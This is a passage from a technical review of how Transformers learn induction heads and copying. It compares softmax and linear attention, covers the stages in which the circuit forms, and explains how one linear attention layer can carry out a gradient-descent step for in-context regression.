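| 100 | averages evenly | averages evenly |
| 300 | jumps to copying | begins to favour the preceding token |
| 800 | copies | copies, with a much sharper pattern |

For softmax attention, the loss hardly changes up to about 300 sequences and then drops abruptly. For linear attention, it falls in two steps. The model first learns to average over the whole sequence, which helps because some of the five tokens are more common than others in any one sequence. Copying then gradually replaces averaging, mostly beyond 400 sequences. Lavie and colleagues say averaging starts at about 100 sequences in the experiments, although their formula gives about 23.

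Physicists would call the softmax jump a first-order phase transition, like water freezing. The formulas suggest why it happens. To move a share $w$ of the weight from the uniform average to the right position, a softmax head with 25 positions needs a score lead of

$$\ln\frac{1+24w}{1-w},$$

and the theory's penalty for large weights grows with the square of this lead. Going from a share of 0.1 to a share of 0.4 multiplies the penalty by less than five, while the improvement in fit can grow about tenfold. A little copying may therefore cost more than it gains when a lot of copying is already worthwhile. With enough data, the best pattern changes from almost none to a lot without passing through the values in between. In linear attention, the penalty and the improvement both start out proportional to the square of the pattern's strength, so once the improvement is larger, the pattern can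 grow smoothly from zero.

At this sequence length, the two kinds of attention need similar amounts of data to start copying. The theory predicts a transition at about 322 sequences for linear attention, close to the 300 for softmax. With a fixed vocabulary, the data needed grows roughly as $L^{3/2}$ for linear attention and as $L \ln^2 L$ for softmax. Sequences ten times as long would therefore need about 32 times as much data with linear attention and 29 times as much with softmax. Sequences a hundred times as long would need 1,000 times as much with linear attention and about 590 times as much with softmax.

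Reliability may matter more. All the softmax runs reached the best solution, but some linear runs got stuck at a worse one. Lavie and colleagues excluded the stuck runs from their main results with Adam, a standard optimiser.

The experiment differs from language-model pretraining in several ways. The model's target was the previous token, whereas a language model learns to copy only because copying helps it predict the next token. The model also had no causal mask, and its input tokens were independent of each other. The theory covers only the previous-token head, so it can't describe the stages in which the heads of a two-layer model form.

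Most importantly, the jump appears as the amount of training data increases, not over training time, since each point on the curve comes from separately trained models. The result therefore doesn't directly explain why the in-context learning score jumps during a single pretraining run, although it makes an abrupt change in softmax models less surprising. Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in softmax models appears without any warning sign. In the theory, this applies to the strength of copying and to the loss, in the limit of very large systems. It doesn't rule out an earlier sign in some other measurement of the weights.

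### Why training sharpens the choice

Once a softmax head scores the right position highest, further training tends to increase that position's lead over the others. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) proved a version of this for the induction head in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*. In their task, the model reads a series of random vectors, then a query vector that resembles one of them, and has to output the vector that came after the matching one. Every example uses new vectors, so the model can't memorise any pairs.

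Ordinary two-layer Transformers learned this task by forming a previous-token head and an induction head, and the loss dropped sharply as the heads appeared. One-layer models never solved it. The mechanism also carried over to images. When the researchers froze a trained model's attention and feed-forward layers and retrained only its input and output layers, the model learned to match pictures of handwritten characters.

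For the proof, they simplified the task so that the query $q$ is identical to the matching vector $e_m$. They froze the first layer as a perfect previous-token head, fixed the values, and trained only the matrix $W$ that compares the query with the keys. The lead of the right position over another position $i$ is then

$$(e_m - e_i)^{\top} W q .$$

Suppose $W$ gives the right position a positive lead in every training example. Doubling $W$ doubles all the leads and makes the output more accurate, but the softmax never gives the other positions a weight of exactly zero. In the cases the theorem covers, no finite $W$ brings the error to zero, so $W$ has to keep growing if training drives the error towards zero. Its direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, the smallest matrix that gives the right position a lead of at least 1 in every example.

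The smallest lead grows slowly, reaching about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tau$ after $\tau$ steps of gradient descent. Late in training, reaching a lead of 9.2 would therefore take about 10,000 times as many steps as reaching 4.6. If the loss were instead the cross-entropy of the attention weight on the right position, the lead would grow as $\ln\tau$, and reaching 9.2 would take about 100 times as many steps as reaching 4.6. These rates are for plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, and the optimisers used for language models may be faster.

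The theorem requires that (1) the vectors are arranged favourably, which is likely for random vectors with enough dimensions, (2) the error approaches zero, and (3) certain interactions between positions stabilise late in training. Gonon and colleagues checked these conditions on one representative run and don't claim that every run meets them. In some configurations, the cosine similarity between $W$ and the max-margin solution reached only 0.8 to 0.95 before training ended. Those runs may have been converging slowly or heading towards a different solution. Because the first layer is frozen, the theorem also can't explain how the two heads form together.

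In this task, the head has to concentrate its attention to get the right answer. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, showed that softmax attention can become concentrated even when the task doesn't require it. Their model outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, and training can change each position's score $a_i$ and value freely. Let $s_i$ be the softmax weight of position $i$, and let $u_i$ measure how far its value points in the right direction, $\beta_*$. In gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, these change at the rates

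$$\dot a_i = \gamma\, s_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j s_j u_j\Big), \qquad \dot u_i = \gamma\,\lVert\beta_*\rVert^2\, s_i ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the remaining error signal. A position's score rises if its value is better than the weighted average. Its weight then tends to rise too, which makes its value improve faster, which in turn raises its score.

With the logistic loss, the two-class form of the loss that language models use, one position's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, although an even average of good values would fit the data just as well. With squared error, $\gamma$ shrinks too quickly for the weights to concentrate fully on one position, so they concentrate only partly.

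This effect depends on training scores and values together, and on the comparison with the average, which comes from dividing by the sum of the weights. The softmax alone therefore doesn't cause it. When the researchers replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight separately, they didn't see the same effect. Linear attention without normalisation uses the scores themselves as weights, and training doesn't push them towards a single position either.

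Varre and colleagues also compared two language models with seven billion weights each, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, matched in their settings and training compute. Heads in the softmax model put a clearly larger share of their attention on a single token. A comparison of two models can't establish that the training dynamics cause this difference, but the theory predicts its direction.

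Attention can concentrate on the wrong token. In the simplified model, when all scores start equal, it concentrates on the position that begins with the best value. In two-layer models trained on an induction task, some softmax heads put more than 90% of their attention on the first token when there was nothing to copy. These heads were more common in forms of attention whose weights are positive and add up to one than in forms that lack one or both properties. The theory helps explain why a softmax head attends to so few tokens, but which tokens those are depends on the task and the starting weights.

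Weights that always add up to one also have a disadvantage. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analysed a task in which several heads have to pick out one relevant token among noise. Ordinary softmax attention performed below the optimum because a redundant head could not be switched off and kept adding noise. A modified softmax that normalises across all the heads together was optimal. Linear attention doesn't have this problem, since all its weights can be zero.

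### Copying without softmax

These results don't show that a model needs softmax to copy. Gonon and colleagues gave an easy version of their task, with eight vectors of 16 numbers each, to four architectures without attention, and matched the models on the computation needed to run them. The GRU, an older recurrent network, reads its input step by step and keeps a running state of fixed size. S4 and H3, which are newer state-space models, also use a fixed-size state, and Hyena uses long convolutions. Noise in the targets made 0.01 the lowest possible error.

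| Model | Training steps | Test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Llama 3 designs | 2,000 | about 0.01 |
| S4 | 20,000 | about 0.05 |
| H3 and Hyena | 20,000 | above 0.1 |
| GRU | 20,000 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Lack of memory is unlikely to explain the recurrent and state-space models' poor results. The eight vectors contain 128 numbers in total, while even one layer of the GRU has a state of 208 numbers. H3 and Hyena's poor results are especially surprising because their designers built them to do well on similar retrieval tasks. But the comparison doesn't include a linear-attention model, so it provides little evidence about softmax in particular.

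Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, made the more direct comparison. They trained language models with about 340 million weights on 15 billion tokens of web text. One used softmax attention, and the others used variants of linear attention. For the copying test they chose DeltaNet, which updates its stored matrix $M$ as follows:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

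Plain linear attention adds $v_t k_t^{\top}$ to its state matrix. DeltaNet first reads the value the matrix already returns for the key $k_t$, subtracts it from the new value, and stores only the difference, scaled by $\beta_t$. When a key repeats, the new value therefore replaces the old one instead of being added to it.

In the test, each model read a passage of ordinary text followed by a repeat of the same passage. The researchers measured how often its top prediction was right during the repeat, always giving it the correct preceding tokens. They then trained both models specifically on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and tested them again.

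| Model | 2,048 tokens, before copy training | 4,096 tokens, before | 4,096 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 95.4% | 33% | 100% |
| DeltaNet | 56% | about 50% | 99.8% |

DeltaNet gets about half the tokens right without having seen the passage, so its 56% means that ordinary pretraining had taught it very little copying at this length. The softmax model scored only 33% because pretraining used stretches of 4,096 tokens, and a passage of that length plus its copy is twice as long. Copy training fixed this for passages of up to 4,096 tokens, but at 8,192 tokens, longer than any passage in that training, the softmax model's accuracy fell to 3%. DeltaNet's accuracy declined more gradually, to 62% at 16,384 tokens.

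### Representing, storing and learning

After copy training, DeltaNet can copy thousands of tokens almost perfectly with the same architecture and amount of memory, and its state can hold everything it needs for 4,096 tokens. Its failure before copy training therefore can't be due to a lack of expressive power or storage.

Storage does set a limit eventually. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured it by training small models to recall random pairs of keys and values, and found that the number of pairs a linear-attention model could recall was close to

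$$\frac{\text{number of entries in the stored matrices}}{32}$$

for a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Adding weights elsewhere in the model made little difference. By this rule, a 64-by-64 matrix can hold about 128 pairs, twice as many as the 64 orthogonal keys it has room for. This is possible because the right token only has to beat the other candidates, so the model can tolerate some interference.

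The rule predicts that, with a larger vocabulary, a layer the size of one in the researchers' language models can recall about 3,600 pairs. When the researchers trained single layers to recall 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet got 3,442 right and plain linear attention got 3,018. Softmax attention has no such fixed limit, because it stores more keys and values as the text gets longer.

On most tokens of ordinary web text, the linear-attention models predicted about as well as the softmax model, with losses between 0.02 nats lower and 0.04 nats higher. The gap was largest where an induction head would help, on rare tokens that appeared for the second time at least 512 tokens after the first, with the same token before them both times. On these, the linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than the softmax model's. When a different token came before the second appearance, the gap was only 0.02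 to 0.20 nats.

A test with edited documents supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the answer to a trivia question in a document and checked whether the models gave the replacement. When asked the question in the usual way, the softmax model gave the replacement 16.4% of the time and the best linear model 14.4%. When the prompt ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

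Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary text provides too weak a training signal for this kind of recall. Only 1.7% of tokens in their sample completed a rare pair that had already occurred in the context. The 31.7% figure from Şahin and colleagues also counts common pairs. But the softmax model learned to copy from the same text, so the weak signal can't be the whole explanation. Linear attention seems to need a stronger signal, which may also be why a two-layer regression model trained successfully only with softmax in its first layer.

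Copy training provides that push, but it lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on text it hadn't already seen from 49.4% to 22.4%. The researchers got better results from a milder change during the last fifth of pretraining, when they repeated some sentences within the same context and gave extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a long context. For all four linear variants, this closed the gap to the ordinary softmax model on distant repeats of rare pairs, but it raised their average perplexity on two standard language-modelling tests by 2.0.

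## The order in which training builds the induction circuit

Each part of an induction circuit lowers the loss only if the others already work to some extent. At first, no later head uses what a previous-token head writes, and an induction head has nothing useful to match. A small improvement to either head hardly changes the loss, so gradient descent improves both slowly.

A model with just three parameters reproduces this effect. Suppose it outputs the product $abc$, the right output is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then raises $a$ at the rate $bc(1-abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01 at first. The three numbers take about 8 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.5, but only another 1.4 to reach 0.9. If $b$ and $c$ are 1 from the start, $a$ rises towards 1 without delay. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz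 and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this toy model, with vectors in place of numbers, to explain why the loss stays flat and then falls suddenly.

### From 19 numbers to three

Muşat and colleagues analysed the same problem in a simplified two-layer Transformer. The model reads $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors that change with every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. Each item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. This lets the first layer learn to connect a label with the item before it.

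With vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 for $D = 64$. Yet training changes them in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of $D$. The reason is symmetry. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating all items and labels together changes neither the distribution of the data nor the average gradient. Let $G$ be a block of the gradient that relates items and labels to one another. It has to satisfy

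$$G = E\,G\,E^{\top}$$

for every rotation or reflection $E$, and only multiples of the identity matrix do. The whole block therefore comes down to a single number. A similar argument leaves two numbers for most blocks that relate positions to one another, and none for blocks that relate content to position. This gives three numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and four in the output layer.

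The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the average gradient over infinite data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Muşat and colleagues also trained the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and the final weights had the predicted structure. Only three of the 19 numbers grew large:

| Number | Layer | Effect when large |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | first attention layer | each label attends to the item before it |
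| $\beta$ | second attention layer | the final item attends to the label that followed its earlier occurrence |
| $\gamma$ | output layer | the model outputs the label that the second layer retrieved |

Together, these three numbers form an induction circuit. When only these three could change, the circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so the other 16 don't seem to help.

### Why the first layer comes last

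To prove the order in which the three numbers grow, Muşat and colleagues assume that nothing else can change, that all the input vectors are at right angles to one another, and that the answer is always the last label. They also assume infinitely small training steps. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1} + \frac{\gamma^2(s^2+2N-1)}{(s+2N-1)^2}, \qquad s = \exp\!\left(\beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\right).$$

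The fraction inside the exponential is the correct label's attention to its item in the first layer. In the second layer, the correct label receives a share $s/(s+2N-1)$ of the attention.

At the start, both layers spread their attention evenly, so they return averages of the context. Outputting such an average is slightly better than outputting nothing, because the right label is part of it. This makes $\gamma$ grow first, but with ten pairs the loss falls only from 1 to 0.95 and then stays almost flat.

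Next, $\beta$ grows. Even an untrained first layer passes a faint trace of each item to its label, which the second layer can match against. Both the trace and the right label's share of attention in the second layer are proportional to $1/N$, so $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $1/N^2$. Finally, $\alpha$ grows, because better attention in the first layer is useful only once the second layer has begun to match.

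Muşat and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ takes a time proportional to $N$ to reach one half, while $\beta$ and $\alpha$ take times proportional to $N^2$. For long contexts, their equations during the flat period simplify to

$$\dot\beta \approx \frac{e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \dot\alpha \approx \frac{\beta\,e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}.$$

The dots denote rates of change. In this approximation, $\beta$ reaches one half after about $N^2$ units of time and $\alpha$ after about $1.7N^2$. Both then rise sharply at about $2.5N^2$, because every increase in $\alpha$ makes both grow faster. Doubling the number of pairs makes each of these times about four times as long.

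In the theorem, the circuit counts as present once all three numbers exceed one half. This happens early, when the loss with ten pairs is still about 0.94. The simplified equations suggest that the time at which the loss actually drops also grows as $N^2$. Lavie and colleagues, who found a sudden transition in a single copying layer as the amount of training data grew, caution that such growth rates alone can't distinguish a true phase transition from a fast but smooth change.

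Muşat and colleagues confirmed the $N^2$ law in their small model, but language models seem to need fewer updates to form induction heads when the context is longer, according to a formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to them. This is compatible with the theorem because the two experiments lengthen the context in different ways. In the item-label task, a longer sequence adds only distractors, and the model still learns from one prediction per sequence. A longer stretch of text adds predictions to each update and gives more tokens a chance to repeat. Muşat and colleagues suggest that bursty text may also shorten the effective context, because repeated items tend to be close together.

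Their model is also simpler than a standard Transformer in ways that could affect the order in which the circuit's parts form. It has no value matrices, it trains on squared error, and each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. They found the same three operations in a more standard two-layer model after training, which supports their description of the finished circuit but doesn't test the order.

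### Counting tokens before counting pairs

Models can also learn simpler ways of using the context before they form an induction circuit. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small attention-only Transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Most chains had two or three different tokens. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself.

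Take the sequence "a b a b a a b b a". The models learned three ways of predicting the next token, in this order:

| Stage | Basis of the prediction | Probability that "b" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, all tokens equally likely | 0.50 |
| 2 | how often each token occurs in the sequence | 0.44 |
| 3 | how often each token followed "a" | 0.67 |

In the example, "b" followed three of the four earlier "a"s. The best estimate adds one to each count, because all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, which gives $(3+1)/(4+2)$. The trained model approximates this estimate by attending to all the tokens that followed an earlier "a", not just the most recent one. Edelman and colleagues call an attention head that does this a statistical induction head.

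The loss fell quickly to about the level achievable by counting single tokens, stayed there for a long time, and then fell quickly again. In one-layer models, the loss never fell a second time. When each token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through four stages and used triples of tokens in the last one.

Edelman and colleagues argue that the second stage may delay the third. In a simplified model, they calculated what each layer learns from the first updates. The second layer soon starts to match identical tokens, but until it does, the gradient in the first layer mostly favours attention to the current token over the previous one. If the first layer attends to the current token and the second layer treats all tokens alike, the model only counts tokens. This simpler solution therefore pulls the first layer towards the current token, while the induction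 circuit needs it to attend to the previous one.

In an experiment to test this, Transformers trained on chains where counting single tokens doesn't help learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when evaluated on the original kind of chain. This supports the idea that token counting delays learning, but changing the chains may also have made the pairs easier to learn. The simplified model is also an imperfect guide, because it spent little or no time at the token-counting stage.

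*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data. With a limited set of chains, a model might memorise them instead of learning to estimate probabilities from context.

There is some evidence of a similar progression in language models. Barez and colleagues describe early checkpoints as predicting from token frequencies, without any benefit from an earlier occurrence of the same pair. But the models could have learned these frequencies across their training data and stored them in their weights, whereas the second stage in the Markov experiment counts tokens in the current sequence. This evidence therefore shows that simple statistics come before copying, but not that language models pass through the Markov experiment's second stage.

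### When a simpler solution helps

A simpler solution can also help the circuit form. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) studied an item-label task with eight pairs per sequence and usually 32 possible labels. The model first learned to guess among the labels in the context, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. After this slow phase, accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100% as the induction circuit formed.

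Reddy then removed the slow phase by using only eight labels and including all of them in every sequence, so that guessing among them brought no improvement. In a simplified model of the circuit, only two of six runs reached the in-context solution, and the other four converged slowly to a worse one. The full two-layer model also learned reliably only when there were more labels than pairs.

Reddy explains the sudden rise by the way the softmaxes in the circuit are nested. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again measure the strength of the first and second attention layers, and let $\xi$ measure how strongly the output layer responds to a retrieved label. The right label's lead over the other labels in the context is then

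$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}.$$

The loss applies another softmax to $z$. At the start, when all three numbers are zero, only $\xi$ can have a nonzero gradient. With $L$ possible labels and $N$ pairs, the size of this gradient is $(L-N)/(L(2N+1))$, which is about 0.044 for 32 labels and eight pairs, and zero for eight labels and eight pairs. As $\xi$ grows, the gradients for the attention layers grow too, until the loss drops sharply at what Reddy calls a cliff.

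Reddy built the three numbers into the model to match its observed behaviour. They correspond to the numbers that Muşat and colleagues derived from the symmetry of the data.

Learning a simpler solution first can help or hinder the induction circuit, possibly depending on whether the circuit can reuse the weights that solution trained. Guessing among the labels in the context trains the output layer, which the induction circuit also needs. Counting tokens in a Markov chain trains the first layer to attend to the wrong token, and later training has to undo this.

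Reddy notes that language models may not need the slow phase. Some represent a token with the same vector in the input and output layers, so the output layer could respond to retrieved tokens from the start. Reddy didn't test this.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh and colleagues tested how the parts interact by controlling some of them throughout training. Each sequence had two labeled pictures of handwritten characters, then a third picture to classify. There were five possible labels, which changed from sequence to sequence. The model first learned to choose between the two labels in the context, so accuracy stayed at 50% for a while before rising to 99.99%.

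In a method called clamping, researchers replaced the activations of selected parts of the model with ideal ones from the start of training and let the model learn the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | similar to the above |
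| whole first layer | matching and copying | sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| copying | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| first layer and copying | matching | close to a smooth exponential |
| first layer and matching | copying | smooth exponential |

The last two rows fit the toy model, in which a number grows without delay if the other two are already in place. The plateau and sudden drop appear when at least two parts have to develop together. Earlier work focused on the previous-token head and matching, but Singh and colleagues found that learning to output the attended token also takes time and affects when the drop occurs.

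Increasing the number of character types slowed only the matching part of the circuit, while increasing the number of labels slowed only the copying part. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay induction heads in language models. They didn't test this, but it fits Godey and Artzi's finding that the output layer loses much of the training signal for copying when the vocabulary is large.

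The smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues, which do the first layer's job, are the closest counterpart to clamping in language models. With them, the jump in in-context learning came earlier in training, as one would expect if the first layer limits how soon the circuit forms. This result doesn't show whether matching or copying develops first in ordinary pretraining.

Having several heads also speeds up learning. Singh and colleagues disabled all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training, and repeated this for each head. Every head could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full model. A model may therefore benefit from spare induction heads during training even if removing one of them later does little harm.

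### How the first layer finds the right token

Growth rates don't explain why the first layer learns to attend to the previous token rather than, say, the one before it. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that the gradient can direct the first layer's attention to the right token in a task where each token depends on at most one earlier token, its "parent". In a Markov chain, the parent is always the previous token.

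Tokens further back can help predict the current token only through its parent, so no other earlier token can carry more information about the current token than the parent does. Nichani and colleagues show that, for this reason, the gradient of the first layer is largest at the parent, so attention to the parent grows fastest.

For a chain with two tokens, their formula becomes especially simple. Let $\lambda$ be 1 minus the probabilities of switching from each token to the other. It is 1 if the chain always repeats the same token and −1 if it always alternates. The training signal for looking back $m$ steps is then

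$$g_m = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^{m+1}\big],$$

averaged over all chains in the training data. If all switching probabilities are equally likely, this gives 1/6 for one step back, 0 for two, 1/15 for three and 0 for four. An even number of steps gives no signal, because chains that tend to repeat cancel out chains that tend to alternate.

This helps explain a pattern that Edelman and colleagues predicted from a simplified model and then saw in small Transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss. The first layer temporarily favours looking back any odd number of tokens, even though only the previous token is useful. The match is good evidence for the theory, because the pattern would be hard to predict just from knowing what the finished circuit does.

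Nichani and colleagues train the first layer before the second, whereas Muşat and colleagues found that the second layer learns first. The results don't conflict, because Nichani and colleagues start the second layer with a weak tendency to match identical tokens and keep it fixed while the first layer learns. This supplies a signal that the first layer would otherwise get only later in training. Their proof therefore shows what the first layer learns, but not when it would learn it in ordinary training.

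Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extend the analysis to chains where each token depends on several previous ones. Their model is closer to a standard Transformer, with several softmax heads, relative position information and a feed-forward layer. They prove that training converges to a generalised induction head. Like the proof by Nichani and colleagues, theirs covers artificial sequences, not text.

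### When the circuit fades

In some small models, training builds an induction circuit and then turns it into something else. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a two-layer attention-only model. The task again had two labelled pictures and a third to classify, but now each of 12,800 character types kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the context or memorise each character's label.

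Swapping the two labels in the context tested whether the model was copying a label or recalling it from memory. Copying would produce the swapped label, and recall would produce the original one. Copying dominated at first, but memory gradually took over. The final model still needed the context, because it used its memory to choose between the two labels there. When the correct label was missing, it did little better than chance.

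The second layer hardly changed during this switch. Replacing its weights at earlier checkpoints with those from the end of training did not alter when the model went from copying to relying on memory. The first layer's heads did change, and attended to the current token instead of the previous one. The second layer still found a label and copied it to the output, but it no longer used the item before the label to find it.

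The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second. Singh and colleagues found that copying could emerge quickly in this task only if the other strategy was slowly developing alongside it. As in Reddy's experiment, a different solution helped the induction circuit form by training a part that both could use.

Copying doesn't always fade. It persisted when the picture to be classified was identical to one in the context, rather than a different drawing of the same character. Reddy also saw no fading, and suggests that fading may happen when larger networks slowly memorise a limited set of training data.

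Something similar may happen to single heads in language models. In Xu's study, for example, an OLMoE head came to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token. An induction head would do this if its keys came to encode each position's own token, much as in Singh and colleagues' small model, but there could be other reasons. Copying as a whole doesn't disappear from language models, probably because ordinary text keeps introducing new names and rare phrases, which a model can't predict from memory.

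## How one attention layer can carry out a gradient step

Suppose a model reads the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and must then supply the partner of 3. Copying can't produce 6, but fitting a straight line to the pairs can. A single layer of linear attention can do a version of this. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, its output equals the prediction of a linear model after one gradient descent step on the pairs in the context.

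### From the gradient to the attention formula

The temporary model predicts $Wx$ and starts at $W = 0$. It therefore predicts zero for every input, and its error on pair $i$ is $-y_i$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, gives

$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_i^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W_1 x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i \cdot x)\,y_i$$

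for a new input $x$. The prediction is a weighted sum of the targets, and each target's weight is the dot product of its own input with the new one. Linear attention computes $W_O\sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i$. The two expressions are the same if the query is $x$, the keys are the inputs $x_i$, the values are the targets $y_i$, and $W_O$ multiplies by $\eta/N$. The layer never forms the matrix $W_1$ but goes straight to the prediction that $W_1$ would make.

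With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, the gradient step gives

$$W_1 = \tfrac{0.4}{2}\,(2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2) = 2, \qquad W_1\cdot 3 = 6 .$$

The attention layer scores the two inputs as $3\cdot 1 = 3$ and $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, and outputs

$$\tfrac{0.4}{2}\,(3\cdot 2 + 6\cdot 4) = 6 .$$

For this to work, each token has to hold an input and its target side by side. The three tokens are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0), with a zero where the query's target is missing. The following matrices do the job:

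$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I .$$

The query and key matrices keep only the input half of a token, and the value matrix keeps only the target half. The layer adds (0, 6) to the last token, changing it from (3, 0) to (3, 6). The last token also attends to itself with a score of 9, but its value is zero, so this does not affect the update.

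The learning rate of 0.4 happens to be ideal for these two inputs. Given (1, 2) and (3, 6) instead, the same layer predicts 12 for the query 3, although the rule is still "double it". The learning rate is part of the layer's weights, so training can only find one that works well on average.

Von Oswald and colleagues flip the sign of the values so that several layers can work in sequence. Each layer then subtracts $W_1 x_i$ from every target in the context, leaving the part that the temporary model doesn't yet predict. In the example, both targets become 0. A second layer that does the same with these remainders carries out the second step of gradient descent. The query's slot ends up holding −6, and the final output reverses the sign. In this stacked version, every pair attends to every other pair, including later ones. A causal mask prevents this, so an ordinary language model could not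 run exactly these steps. With one layer, the mask makes no difference because the query comes last.

### What training finds

To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on newly generated regression problems throughout training. Each problem had ten input-target pairs, with ten numbers per input and one per target, and a new random linear rule generated the targets without noise. The loss measured only the error in the query prediction. For comparison, they took one gradient step from zero weights on the same pairs, with a learning rate tuned on 10,000 problems.

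The trained layer reached the same loss as the gradient step and made nearly the same predictions. Its predictions also changed in almost the same way when the query changed. A different computation could still produce similar results, so the researchers also compared the weights. In a linear layer, scaling $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ up and $W_O W_V$ down by the same factor does not change the output. After correcting for this, they averaged the trained products with the constructed ones, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either original.

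The layer also fails where the gradient step fails. On inputs larger than those in training, both got worse, because a learning rate tuned for small inputs is too high for large ones. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, its output soon diverged, as did repeated gradient steps with the same tuned rate. In both cases, scaling each update down to 75% of its size made the loss fall steadily over 50 applications.

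A layer learns to behave like gradient descent only if it is trained on enough problems. Training on a fixed set of 128 problems wasn't enough, but a layer trained on more than about 2,000 matched gradient descent almost perfectly.

One gradient step is a poor way to solve these problems, though. Ten noise-free pairs determine ten unknown weights exactly, so a method that solved the equations would make no error.

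### Why one step is the best a linear layer can do

The result isn't an accident of these experiments, as three groups proved in 2023: Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*); Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*); and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*). All three groups studied one linear attention layer with joined tokens and drew a new linear rule for each context from a standard Gaussian distribution.

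| Proof | Inputs | Noise in targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | standard Gaussian | yes | every optimal layer takes one gradient step |
| Ahn and colleagues | Gaussian, any covariance | no | one preconditioned step is optimal |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gaussian, any covariance | no | training from a suitable start reaches the optimum |

The first proof starts from ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), the best possible predictor for noisy linear data. Mahankali and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the layer's loss is the average squared distance between the linear model it effectively uses and the ridge solution. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, which one linear attention layer cannot do because it can only multiply and add. The closest it can get to the ridge solution is a gradient step.

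The formula of Ahn and colleagues shows how close that is. For standard Gaussian inputs with $d$ entries, the best learning rate is $N/(N+d+1)$. A short calculation then gives the expected squared error, as a share of the error from always predicting zero:

$$\frac{d+1}{N+d+1}.$$

With ten pairs and ten entries per input, the optimal layer still has 52% of that error. With 100 pairs, it has 10%.

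A plain gradient step does badly when some inputs vary more than others. If one entry has a variance of 4 and another a variance of 1, a step with a learning rate of 1 recovers about four times the true weight for the first and about the right weight for the second. No single learning rate fixes both. The optimal layer instead multiplies the gradient by a matrix that gives each direction its own step size, which is what "preconditioned" means. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, the step size is

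$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

For variances of 4 and 1 and a context of 20 pairs, this gives step sizes of about 0.22 and 0.77. As the number of pairs grows, they approach the inverse variances, 1/4 and 1. With few pairs, the second term in the denominator makes the steps smaller.

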